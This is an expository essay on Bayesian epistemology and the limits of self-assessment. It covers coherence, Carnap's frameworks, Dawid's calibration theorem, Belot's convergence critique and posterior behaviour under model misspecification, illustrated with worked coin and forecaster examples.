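# Which questions about an AI's beliefs can only be answered from outside its own framework

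## What does it mean to question a set of beliefs from outside?

A subjective probability is a number that represents how strongly someone believes something. A forecaster may give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 while a colleague with different information gives it 0.6, without either having made a mistake. Philosophers call these numbers credences. Bayesianism is the theory of how credences should fit together and change. It is a leading account of rational belief in philosophy, a large school in statistics, and a common starting point for theorists who ask how an ideal AI system would reason.

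The probabilities an agent starts from, before the evidence in question, are its prior. When evidence arrives the agent updates: it drops the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the rest until they again sum to one. The result is its posterior. Suppose that a box holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and the agent draws one without looking. Three possibilities are open before the first toss: the fair coin landing heads (probability 1/4), the fair coin landing tails (1/4), and the two-headed coin landing heads (1/2). The coin lands heads. The agent strikes out the tails possibility and multiplies the other two by 4/3, which leaves 1/3 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the two-headed one. Bayes' rule packs the same steps into a formula for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

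P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here that is (1 × 1/2) ÷ 3/4, which is 2/3 again. A second head would raise the figure to 4/5, while a tail would reduce it to zero permanently.

An agent is coherent if its credences obey the laws of probability. The best-known argument for coherence is based on betting, and Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), uses it to define the term: a coherent agent never regards as fair a combination of bets that is certain to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its denial. The agent will therefore pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is false. Exactly one of the tickets pays, so the agent spends $105 to collect $100 whether or not the claim is true. The agent can find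 this fault itself by arithmetic, without checking anything in the world.

### What coherence leaves open

But this test excludes very little. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent. If the weather followed that pattern, every bet at the person's own odds would break even, so no set of bets is certain to lose. Kadane expected that before many days had passed, the person would see an event to which they had given probability zero. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so it would give no posterior.

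Some philosophers ask for more than coherence in this sense and forbid assigning probability zero to anything possible. This rules out Kadane's forecaster, who is certain about the weather, but not a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.99 on odd days. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, imagines "irrational Ira", who is coherent and certain that the moon is made of green cheese, and a slightly less opinionated Ira with credence 0.99. The second Ira also passes the stricter test but is hardly an improvement.

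Evidence does not automatically repair a strange prior either, because the prior determines which way the evidence pushes. After seeing a hundred black ravens, one coherent agent grows more confident that the next raven will be black, while another grows less confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we cannot tell from coherence and updating alone which of them is right. Subjective Bayesians accept this and allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further rules, and the most popular is to spread probability evenly over hypotheses that the evidence does not distinguish. Beddor doubts that this helps. An agent that spreads its prior evenly over worlds where the past is a guide to the future and worlds where it misleads can see any number of green emeralds and still have no reason to expect the next one to be green.

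Beddor argues that the standard arguments for Bayesian rules show an agent how to do best from its own point of view, but that for all they show, "your credences might be highly unreliable". He proposes an external standard, under which a prior is justified insofar as it reliably tracks features of the world. No agent can establish by reflection alone that its prior does this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008) shows how fully an agent can approve of its own prior. Someone who thinks a lottery ticket has one chance in a hundred million of winning expects any other number to be a worse forecast, and so has no wish to change it. An agent born with a prior of 0.9 for winning reasons the same way, so each expects the other's number to do badly. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who judges these two agents also uses a prior. An outside view is therefore outside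 one particular agent's assumptions, but it still depends on other assumptions.

An agent's framework consists of its hypotheses, its prior and its update rule. If the agent acts as well as predicts, the framework also includes its utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them. An inside question is one the agent can answer by computing with this framework, such as how likely rain is tomorrow given the weather so far. An outside question is about whether the framework fits the world or some purpose, and answering it requires a standard that the framework does not provide.

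### Carnap's two kinds of question

Carnap (1950) developed a well-known earlier version of this idea in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, where he asked what philosophers are doing when they argue over whether numbers or physical things exist. He said that to speak about a new kind of entity, people have to adopt new forms of expression with rules for using them, and he called such a system a linguistic framework. Internal questions are those asked within a framework. For example, people can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk within the framework of everyday things and settle it by looking, or ask whether there is a prime above a hundred within the framework of numbers and settle it by proof.

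External questions are about a system as a whole, such as whether the world of things is real. For Carnap, this question has no true or false answer, because being real in the scientific sense means having a place in the system, and the system has no place in itself. The thesis that the thing world is real "cannot be formulated in the thing language". We can only make a practical decision about whether to keep using that language. Carnap thought facts could inform the decision, since how efficient, fruitful and simple a framework proves in use is a factual matter, and one of degree. These facts can make a framework advisable to keep, but they do not show that it is true.

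Priors can be treated similarly. It is odd to ask whether a prior is true, since it spreads its weight over many hypotheses and asserts none of them outright. Whether to keep using it is a decision, and how well it serves is a factual question whose answer is a matter of degree. The comparison has limits, though. In a note to a later printing, Carnap reserved the word "framework" for a system of linguistic expressions, and a prior is much more than a vocabulary. Scholars also disagree about what he meant. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses a reading by Matti Eklund on which a framework is simply a natural language. On that reading, whether someone's prior suits the local weather would be a question internal to English.

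Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, rejected the division altogether. He argued that which side "there are numbers" falls on can depend on whether a notation uses a separate style of variable for numbers, which is close to a matter of typography. More fundamentally, Carnap needed a firm line between truths that hold by the rules of a language and truths of fact, and Quine denied that there was one. Without that line, he argued, questions about what exists "end up on a par with questions of natural science". He would agree that we choose a framework for convenience, but only if Carnap conceded the same for every scientific hypothesis.

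The objection is weaker when the framework is stated mathematically. A list of hypotheses and a prior over them usually make it clear whether the agent can compute an answer to a question. Quine's point still applies in another form, because which questions count as outside depends on the list. For example, whether today's rain makes rain tomorrow more likely is an outside question for an agent that assumes all days are independent. It becomes an inside question if the agent's list includes a hypothesis on which wet days cluster.

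### Three readings of "only from outside"

The claim that a question about an agent's beliefs is meaningful only from outside the agent's framework can mean at least three things, which require different remedies.

Questioning a set of beliefs from outside can mean asking a question that the agent holding them cannot express. This is the reading closest to Carnap. An agent that assigns probabilities only to statements about rain has no statement that means "my list of hypotheses leaves out the truth", so it cannot assign that possibility any probability. If this can be fixed, the agent needs a richer set of statements.

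It can also mean that the agent can express the question, but coherence fixes the answer in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an agent that wonders whether it is overconfident. Suppose the agent gives a claim a probability of 0.995, knows that it does, and asks how likely it is that it is more than 99 percent sure of the claim and the claim is false. The agent already knows that the first part is true, so the probability of both is just the probability that the claim is false, 0.005. It cannot coherently put its risk of error at 5 percent while it keeps its 0.995. An observer can coherently do so, and the agent could do so about anybody else. The most general result of this type is Dawid's theorem, that a coherent forecaster is certain its forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run.

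There may be a way around this problem. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has proposed that a self-doubting agent distinguish its credence in a claim from its estimate of how often such claims are objectively true when it holds that credence. Coherence alone does not require the two to match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent with even slight uncertainty about its own credences can coherently believe that they are far off. So whether the answer is foregone depends on what the agent knows about itself and how it asks the question.

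On the remaining reading, the agent can see that something is wrong but cannot correct it without breaking its own rules. Dawid considers a forecaster who finds that rain has followed only 20 percent of his "30 percent" forecasts. He cannot coherently change today's forecast from 30 percent to 20, though that seems sensible, because he already knew his whole record when he arrived at 30. The change would give one event two probabilities on the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in cases of self-doubt. The agent can admit that it is unreliable and revise its beliefs, but then it is incoherent. It can also stay coherent and either revise for no reason it can state or ignore the evidence.

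Statisticians run into the same difficulty with priors. *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, a blog post on Bayesian Spectacles, quotes a 2017 article in which Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig write that adjusting a prior after seeing the data "violates coherence". The post disputes a related claim, that data cannot even be used to evaluate a subjective prior. The two claims are distinct because an agent might be allowed to judge its prior poor but not to replace it.

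People easily confuse the three readings because the agent can carry on as before in all of them. But a richer language doesn't help an agent that already sees the problem and isn't allowed to act on it, and permission to revise doesn't help an agent that is certain in advance that it will pass every test. The following sections examine which reading holds, and for which agents.

### The alternating coin

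The running example is an agent that watches a coin and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent is sure that the tosses are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, which is the probability of a 1 on any toss. It does not know the bias, and its prior is uniform, meaning that it spreads its probability evenly over all values from 0 to 1.

After n tosses with r ones, Bayes' rule weights each possible bias θ in proportion to θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n − r), the probability of that record if θ were the true bias. The agent's forecast for the next toss is the average of θ under those weights, and this comes to

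(r + 1) / (n + 2).

Dawid uses the same forecaster as an illustration. The formula is a form of Laplace's rule of succession. Zabell (1989) traces the rule's history from Bayes, Price and Laplace to Bruno de Finetti, including the considerable ridicule it received from Venn and Keynes.

The world, meanwhile, alternates strictly: 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on without end. These are the agent's first six forecasts.

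| Toss | Ones so far (r) | Tosses so far (n) | Forecast for a 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.500 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.600 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3/6 = 0.500 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | 0 |

The forecast is exactly one half before every odd-numbered toss and slightly higher before every even-numbered one. The difference shrinks as more tosses are recorded.

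The agent can also work out how probable this record was at the start. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to each outcome (1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7) yields 1/140. It gave the same probability to three ones followed by three zeros, and to each of the other eighteen ways of arranging three ones and three zeros, because its formula uses only the counts. Somebody reading down the last column of the table would look at the order and wonder whether the tosses are independent, a question the agent had settled before the first toss.

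## Can a coherent agent discover that it is badly calibrated?

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can check this by counting. The agent that watches the coin has such a record, and so does a weather forecaster who finds out each day whether yesterday's forecast came true. A coherent agent can do this counting, but it cannot conclude from a bad record that its forecasts are off.

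### Eighty days out of a hundred

Dawid first considers a forecaster who states a median every evening for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. He thinks the maximum is as likely to exceed this median as not. The next day he learns the actual maximum and uses it, with everything else he knows, to choose the next median. Suppose the maximum exceeds his median on 80 of the first 100 days.

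By definition, he gave each of these events a probability of 1/2, knowing how all the earlier days had turned out. Under his distribution, the 100 events therefore behave exactly like tosses of a fair coin. Each has probability 1/2 whatever happened on the earlier ones, so every particular record of 100 days has probability (1/2)^100. The total probability of the records with 80 or more hits is about 6 in 10 billion.

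An onlooker would say that the medians are too low and would add a few degrees to the next one. The forecaster cannot coherently do this because he already knew his whole record when he chose the median for day 101, so he has to regard the 80 days as bad luck. Dawid's rain forecaster could not change his 30 percent to 20 for the same reason.

Lad, in *The calibration question*, accepts that a subjectivist may well blame particular bad experiences on luck, but adds that they must balance this against a sense that their own knowledge is inadequate. It is hard to see where that sense of inadequacy could enter here. If the forecaster had any doubts about his knowledge that bore on tomorrow's temperature, his distribution already included them when he chose the median.

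### Dawid's theorem

The general result covers any sequence of forecasts and almost any way of choosing which days to check. Let Π be the forecaster's whole probability distribution, over everything he might ever observe, and let Bᵢ be everything he knows by day i. The other symbols are:

- Yᵢ is 1 if the event in question (rain, say) happens on day i, and 0 otherwise.
- Ỹᵢ is the forecast for day i, which is the probability that Π gives to Yᵢ = 1 in light of Bᵢ₋₁, the forecaster's knowledge on the day before.
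- ξᵢ is 1 if day i belongs to a test set, and 0 otherwise. An inspector may choose the test days by any rule that uses only the information in Bᵢ₋₁.
- νₖ is the number of test days up to day k, pₖ is the proportion of them on which the event happened, and πₖ is the average forecast on them.

The theorem is that, with Π-probability one, if νₖ → ∞ then pₖ − πₖ → 0.

The forecaster is certain that his average forecast and the observed frequency of rain will converge on any endless test set. To check ordinary calibration at 30 percent, the inspector picks the days when the forecast is close to 30 percent. The forecaster is also certain of passing if the inspector picks Sundays, days that follow rain, or days that follow a run of bad forecasts. But the inspector must choose each day before seeing that day's weather, because picking only dry days would make pₖ zero for any forecaster.

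The five-step proof relies on the fact that the forecaster expects his errors to average zero, so from his point of view they are like winnings in a fair game.

1. Multiply the error on each test day by one over that day's place in the test set, so that the first test day has weight 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3. In symbols, Xᵢ = ξᵢ(Yᵢ − Ỹᵢ)/νᵢ, or zero if there have been no test days yet. The day before, the forecaster already knows everything in this expression except Yᵢ, and his expectation of Yᵢ is Ỹᵢ. His expectation of Xᵢ is therefore zero.
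2. Add up these weighted errors to get a running total, Uₖ = X₁ + … + Xₖ. Since he always expects the next step to be zero on average, his expectation of the next total is the current total. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.
3. Show that the total cannot spread out very far. The variance of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is at most 1/4, so the nth test day adds at most 1/(4n²) to the expected square of the total. Whichever days the inspector picks, the expected square is never more than ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …), or about 0.411.
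4. Apply the martingale convergence theorem, by which a martingale whose expected square stays below a fixed bound settles down to a finite limit with probability one.
5. Apply Kronecker's lemma, a fact about ordinary sums. If the errors weighted by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a sum that settles down, then the plain average of the errors goes to zero. That average is pₖ − πₖ.

Every expectation in this proof, and the "probability one" in the result, is calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities. No step uses any fact about the weather, so the theorem applies equally to an excellent forecaster and to Kadane's forecaster, who is certain of rain on odd-numbered days.

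Similar arithmetic shows that if the test set is sure to reach n days, the forecaster's expectation of the squared gap between the frequency and his average forecast is at most 1/(4n). With 10,000 test days, he expects a gap of about half a percentage point or less.

The alternating coin shows that this certainty can be misplaced. Dawid suggests testing this kind of agent on the tosses that follow a 1. The agent is certain that, on these tosses, its average forecast and the frequency of ones will converge. But in the alternating sequence every toss after a 1 is a 0, so the frequency stays at zero while the forecasts approach one half.

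### Learning without recalibrating

The agent learns from outcomes by moving probability among the hypotheses on its list. If the coin had produced 80 ones in 100 tosses, the agent's next forecast for a 1 would be 81/102, or about 0.79. A temperature forecaster who suspected that his methods ran cold would likewise have raised his medians after the first few warm days. Once the agent has updated in this way, it cannot correct its forecasts further on the grounds that they have been off.

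The result depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that an assessor who knows all previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated. Without this feedback, an assessor who thinks the order of the events doesn't matter expects to be calibrated only if they also think the events are independent.

For example, suppose someone answers a thousand quiz questions and sees no solutions until the end. She thinks the quiz is equally likely to be an easy one, on which she would get 90 percent right, or a hard one, on which she would get 70 percent right. She therefore gives each answer an 80 percent chance of being right. Her forecasts are coherent, yet she is nearly certain that the proportion of right answers will not be close to 80 percent. If she saw each solution before going on to the next question, she would soon work out which kind of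 quiz it was. Her forecasts would move towards 70 or 90 percent, and from then on she would expect them to match the proportion of answers she got right.

Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, called a person "potentially miscalibrated" if they are unsure whether their future probabilities will match the observed frequencies, and argued that such a person never regards two events as independent. The quiz-taker is one example, because one right answer makes her slightly more confident about the next. Dawid showed that a potentially miscalibrated person who receives feedback cannot be coherent, so a coherent person can doubt their calibration only while the outcomes are still unknown.

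Recalibration also faces a simpler obstacle, which does not depend on the order in which the agent learns things. People sometimes propose a correction curve f, so that the agent says f(p) whenever it would have said p. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved that the agent stays coherent only if the curve changes nothing. Suppose there are n equally likely events, exactly one of which must happen. The agent gives each of them 1/n, and the corrected values must still add up to one, so f(1/n) = 1/n. With four such events, for instance, cutting every "25 percent" to 20 leaves a total of only 80 percent. An event made up of k of the n events has probability k/n, and its corrected value must be k × f(1/n), which is also k/n.

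This proof assumes that the correction depends only on the stated probability. It does not rule out lowering an 80 percent forecast of rain to 70 and raising the matching 20 percent for dry weather to 30, which could help a forecaster who habitually overpredicts rain. Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that if a blanket correction improves someone's numbers, those numbers were not coherent probabilities, so such a correction doesn't help an agent that is coherent but wrong. They think incoherence is quite possible in the answers people give in psychology experiments.

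### Scores and choices

The agent might try to evaluate itself by a standard other than calibration, such as a score for its predictions. One such score, the log score, is a penalty of −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the agent gave to what actually happened. The penalty is one bit if q was 1/2, three bits if q was 1/8, and infinite if q was zero.

Suppose that the agent gives the possible outcomes probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and considers announcing q₁, q₂ and so on instead. By its own probabilities, the expected extra penalty for switching is

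Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This quantity is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is never negative. To see why, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Summing over the outcomes to which the agent gives positive probability,

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ (qᵢ / pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0

The last step holds because the pᵢ sum to one and the qᵢ to at most one. Inverting the fraction reverses the sign, and changing the base of the logarithm only rescales the result. The extra penalty is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters always expect to do best by announcing their actual probabilities.

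The two forecasters from earlier give rain tomorrow probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The first expects a penalty of 0.72 bits for her own forecast and 0.85 for her colleague's. The colleague expects 0.97 bits for his own and 1.12 for hers. Each expects the other to do worse, as in Yudkowsky's lottery example, and by the inequality this happens with any two distributions that differ. It happens even when the rival's forecasts are perfect. The agent watching the coin expects an infinite penalty for a rival who is certain of the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, because it thinks a digit might repeat, and a single repeat would make the penalty infinite. On the actual sequence, the rival's penalty is zero. The agent can see this by adding up the past penalties, but it will still expect its own forecast for the next toss to be the best.

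An agent that maximises expected utility also cannot expect any other available action to do better than the one it takes, because it chooses the action that does best on average under its own probabilities. Suppose somebody offers the coin-watcher even-money bets of a dollar on each toss. It is indifferent before every odd-numbered toss, when its forecast is one half. Before the second toss it assigns a probability of 2/3 to a 1, so it bets on a 1, expecting to gain about 33 cents, and loses the dollar. Before the fourth it expects to gain 20 cents and loses again, and it will go on losing every bet that it expects to gain from.

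A coherent agent can still take advice. If its prior implies that a colleague tends to know things the agent does not, the colleague's forecast is evidence, and the agent may come to agree with that forecast completely. But the agent cannot prefer the colleague's probabilities to its own when both have the same information.

### Is coherence to blame?

Dawid's theorem shook his confidence in "the universal applicability of the theory of coherence". He was persuaded by a version of what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give probability zero to an event they cannot reasonably ignore. Forecasters cannot reasonably ignore miscalibration, because real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, but a coherent forecaster must give it probability zero.

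Dawid noted that there would be no dilemma if the forecaster were a statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program tuned on one set of patients and then applied to others. People use such a program tentatively and change or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. Dawid argued that people should treat their own probability distributions the same way, a view he likened to George Box's account of science as a succession of models under test. He admitted that this is incoherent, that he saw no clear principles for doing it, and that it might not produce better forecasts. He doubted that a coherent forecaster could avoid the conflict by monitoring their own record. Oakes (1985) ruled this out by showing how to construct, for any given forecaster, a sequence of weather outcomes on which that forecaster is miscalibrated.

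In the comment printed with Dawid's article, Kadane did not criticize the theorem or find its conclusion unreasonable. He read the conclusion as the belief that in the infinitely far future he will have learned everything about tomorrow's rain except what is pure chance. He also complained that Dawid was vague about which finite record should persuade a forecaster that he is miscalibrated, since no finite record determines a limit. He added that nobody has a distribution like Π, because to write it down, a forecaster would have to decide in advance how to respond to every future observation and meteorological theory. Kadane questioned why a forecaster who had done this should change anything now.

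Human forecasters have a good defence, because they can say that they had never thought of the possibility that now troubles them. A machine that computes its forecasts from a fully specified prior can't say this. The objection about vagueness doesn't apply to the median case, which doesn't involve a limit. Within a hundred days, a forecaster can see an event he considered nearly impossible and still have no coherent way to count it as evidence against his distribution.

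Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, argued that long-run calibration gives no grounds for preferring one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster who receives feedback is practically certain of being calibrated in the long run. This is true of the forecasters' expectations, which are all equally favourable, but their actual records can still differ. An inspector who compares those records is using information that the theorem does not supply.

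### Belot's charge of arrogance

Calibration is one case of a more general pattern. Convergence theorems show that, under some conditions, Bayesian agents are certain that their beliefs will converge to the truth as evidence accumulates. Bayesians have often cited these theorems in support of their position, because the theorems seem to show that the choice of prior does not matter much in the end. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), argued that the theorems are a liability. In his view, they make "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory", because the agent must be certain of success even at tasks where failure is the normal outcome.

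Belot's main example is an agent that sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block of digits forever. Every finite record is compatible with both answers. The agent succeeds if its probability for "periodic" eventually stays at one half or above when the sequence is periodic, and eventually stays below one half when it isn't. He uses "failure set" for the set of sequences on which a prior does not succeed.

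No prior has an empty failure set. Some priors are open-minded, meaning that after any record, some continuations would bring the agent's probability to one half or above and others would bring it below. An adversary can defeat such an agent by alternating forever between blocks of digits that push its probability to one half or above and blocks that push it below. If the prior is not open-minded, then after some record the agent's probability stays on the same side of one half whatever comes later, and the agent will be wrong on some of the continuations. The coin-watcher's prior is not open-minded. It gives probability zero to periodic sequences from the start, so the coin-watcher remains certain that the alternating sequence is not periodic, however long the sequence goes on.

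For open-minded priors, the failures are also typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a growing sequence. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always steer the result into it. Against an open-minded agent, the second player can easily force failure by adding, on every turn, one block that pushes the agent's probability up and another that pushes it down. The agent still assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails.

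Belot compares this problem with others, and the agent's confidence turns out to have little to do with how hard a problem is.

| Problem | How typical agents fare | Does the agent expect to succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bias of a coin from endless tosses | They converge to the truth, whatever the bias | Certain |
| Find the chances of a process with infinitely many possible outcomes | They fail for typical values of the chances | Certain |
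| Decide whether a sequence of digits is periodic | Every agent fails on infinitely many sequences, and open-minded agents fail on typical ones | Certain |
| Find which way a coin is biased, and also whether it is a nickel, dime or quarter | They learn the bias but not the denomination | Not certain |

In the second problem, an agent can start out taking the true hypothesis seriously and still become ever more confident of a false one on ordinary data. The last row shows that coherent agents can recognize some of their limits. They know that tosses carry no information about a coin's denomination, because their own hypotheses predict the same tosses for a nickel and a dime.

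Belot concedes that every method of guessing whether a sequence is periodic, Bayesian or not, fails on some sequences. He objects that a person could adopt such a method and still think there was some chance it would fail, whereas a Bayesian agent is not allowed to think so. The agent can fail even though it sees every digit correctly and eventually rules out every false sequence, so these failures are not far-fetched sceptical scenarios.

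### Can a Bayesian be more modest?

Some critics object to the topological standard. According to Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* (2024), the sequences in which the frequency of ones settles at one half have probability one for a fair coin but are topologically negligible. On a typical sequence in Belot's sense, the running frequency of ones forever swings between values arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. Someone who tosses an ordinary coin and expects the frequency to settle is therefore also expecting an atypical sequence, and few people would call that arrogant. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, sees no reason why rational degrees of belief should follow topology.

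This weakens the claim that failure is the normal outcome, but part of Belot's case survives without topology. Every prior fails on infinitely many sequences in the periodicity problem, no finite record rules them all out, and the agent gives all of them together a probability of zero. Zaffora Blando quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms's reply that it makes no sense to ask such an agent why the real sequence should not be one of these, because "The measure in question is your degree of belief." That is true, but it explains the agent's certainty and does not show that it is justified. Zaffora Blando herself says that the convergence theorem does not guarantee reliability from a third-person standpoint. She takes the theorem to show that a coherent agent cannot be a sceptic about learning from experience.

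Zaffora Blando also shows that the agent's estimates converge to the truth on every sequence if it gives every finite record a positive probability and the quantity it is estimating is continuous. A quantity is continuous if enough digits determine it as closely as one likes. Examples include measuring a temperature to more and more decimal places and finding out whether the first hundred patients in a trial recovered. Convergence is at least typical for several closely related classes of problem, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems where it is not. So the agent's certainty is well founded for questions that finite evidence can answer at least approximately, and Belot's worry applies only to more complex ones.

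Huttegger argues that the worry largely disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations. After a million digits, a coherent agent can, and usually will, give a positive probability to favoring the wrong answer. This reasonably answers the charge that the agent must put its chance of failure at zero. It helps less with Dawid's problem, because the forecaster with the poor medians did give his record a positive probability, and this did not allow him to recalibrate. In a later paper, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger accepts that standard probability theory cannot adequately express the idea that some hypotheses stay out of reach however much evidence one has. He proposes a nonstandard framework in which convergence fails with positive probability for some hypotheses.

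Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, instead gives up countable additivity, one of the laws of probability. Under this rule, when infinitely many mutually exclusive events can be put in a list, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The rule excludes, for example, a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every number has the same chance, because each number would have to have probability zero and the zeros would not add up to one. The convergence theorems depend on countable additivity, but neither Bruno de Finetti nor Leonard Savage required it in their theories of coherence. Without it, Elga argues, a Bayesian may be as humble as they like about converging to the truth. Dawid believed that dropping the rule would not change his general conclusion, and the calculation for the 100 medians does not use it.

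Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart developed Elga's idea in 2019. They call an agent modest about a hypothesis if it gives its own failure set a positive probability. No agent can be modest about everything, so they require modesty only where the failure set is topologically typical, and they show that some priors without countable additivity meet this requirement.

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, object that this modesty has no effect on what the agent does. One of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions mixes an ordinary prior and a strange one, weighted, for example, 70 and 30 percent. The strange prior is certain that the frequency of ones will swing forever between 0 and 1. It also gives probability one to every finite beginning of one particular sequence but probability zero to the complete sequence, which is possible only without countable additivity. The mixed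 agent starts with a probability of 30 percent that the frequency will swing forever. As soon as a digit differs from the particular sequence, the strange prior's weight falls to zero. The agent's probability that the frequency will swing forever then also falls to zero and stays there, whether or not the frequency does so.

Before seeing any digits, this agent assigns a 30 percent probability to becoming permanently certain of something false. If this happens, the false certainty feels no different from a true one, and the agent acts on it in every later decision. Gong and colleagues think it is wrong to call such an agent modest. They also describe a different mixture that leaves an agent permanently in doubt. Its two components assign the same probability to every finite record and differ only about what happens in the limit, so an agent that starts with a 30 percent probability of endless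 swings keeps that probability whatever it observes.

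## What happens when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses?

A model or prior is misspecified if the truth is not among its hypotheses. The coin-watcher's prior is an example, because it contains every possible bias but no hypothesis on which one toss affects the next. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains why this is usually worse than starting with poor weights on a set of hypotheses that includes the truth. The starting weights matter less as observations accumulate, but more data generally does not fix misspecification.

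The truth is usually not among the agent's hypotheses. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that all the models used in social science are false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where the posterior goes in such cases. Under fairly mild conditions, it ends up on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth in relative entropy, the expected extra log-score penalty from forecasting with a hypothesis instead of the true distribution. Write d(θ) for this penalty per observation and d* for its smallest value on the agent's list. After n observations, the posterior is roughly

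prior(θ) × 2^(−n(d(θ) − d*))

so any hypothesis that is even slightly further from the truth than the best one loses ground exponentially. The formula compares each hypothesis with the best on the list, and d* itself can be large.

On the alternating sequence, a forecaster who knows the pattern has a log loss of zero. The loss is 1 bit per toss for the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and about 1.03 bits for a bias of 0.6. The difference is small, but after 1,000 tosses it favours the fair coin over the 0.6 bias by about 700 million to one. After 10,000 tosses the agent is 95 percent sure that the bias is between 0.49 and 0.51. It is then almost certain that it is watching independent tosses of a fair coin, although every toss is predictable.

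Misspecification also distorts how sure the agent is. Suppose a faulty recorder writes down each toss of a fair coin ten times. The agent receives 1,000 results from 100 tosses and treats them as independent. The range that it is 95 percent sure contains the coin's bias will include the true value only about half the time.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of an agent that thinks a coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, when the coin is fair. Each extra head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four, and each extra tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, there is about a 37 percent chance that heads or tails leads by ten or more, in which case the agent gives odds of at least a million to one in favour of one of two equally bad hypotheses.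 As the tosses continue, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, and the agent keeps switching which hypothesis it is nearly certain of. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions that rule out this behaviour.

### Doing worse than the closest hypothesis

Even when a single closest hypothesis exists, the agent may take a very long time to find it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that the posterior concentrates near the closest hypotheses for a wide class of models, but under stronger conditions than those needed when the model is correct. Grünwald and van Ommen showed what can happen in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics.

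In one simulation, an outcome depended on four of fifty measured quantities, and a Bayesian average over models that used more or fewer of the fifty predicted it. Every model assumed that all data points were equally noisy, but half had no noise and sat exactly at zero, while the other half were noisier than the best model assumed. That best model was among those being averaged. It used the right four quantities and made the best possible predictions of the outcome, and its estimate of its own average error was correct.

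The posterior concentrated instead on models that used far more quantities. Up to about 100 data points, the Bayesian's average squared error was about three times that of the best model, and the Bayesian also overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. The same method did very well when the noise really was even. With misspecified data, it recovered only at much larger sample sizes, and more slowly when there were 100 quantities to choose from. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many quantities, as Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 for a more artificial problem.

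The trouble arises because a Bayesian forecast is a weighted average over hypotheses, and an average of several wrong hypotheses can differ from all of them. Here the averaged forecast was very confident at the noiseless points, which gave it a better log score than any single hypothesis on the list, although its predicted values elsewhere were poor. Bayes' rule gives more weight to hypotheses that assign the data higher probability, so it did not correct the poor values.

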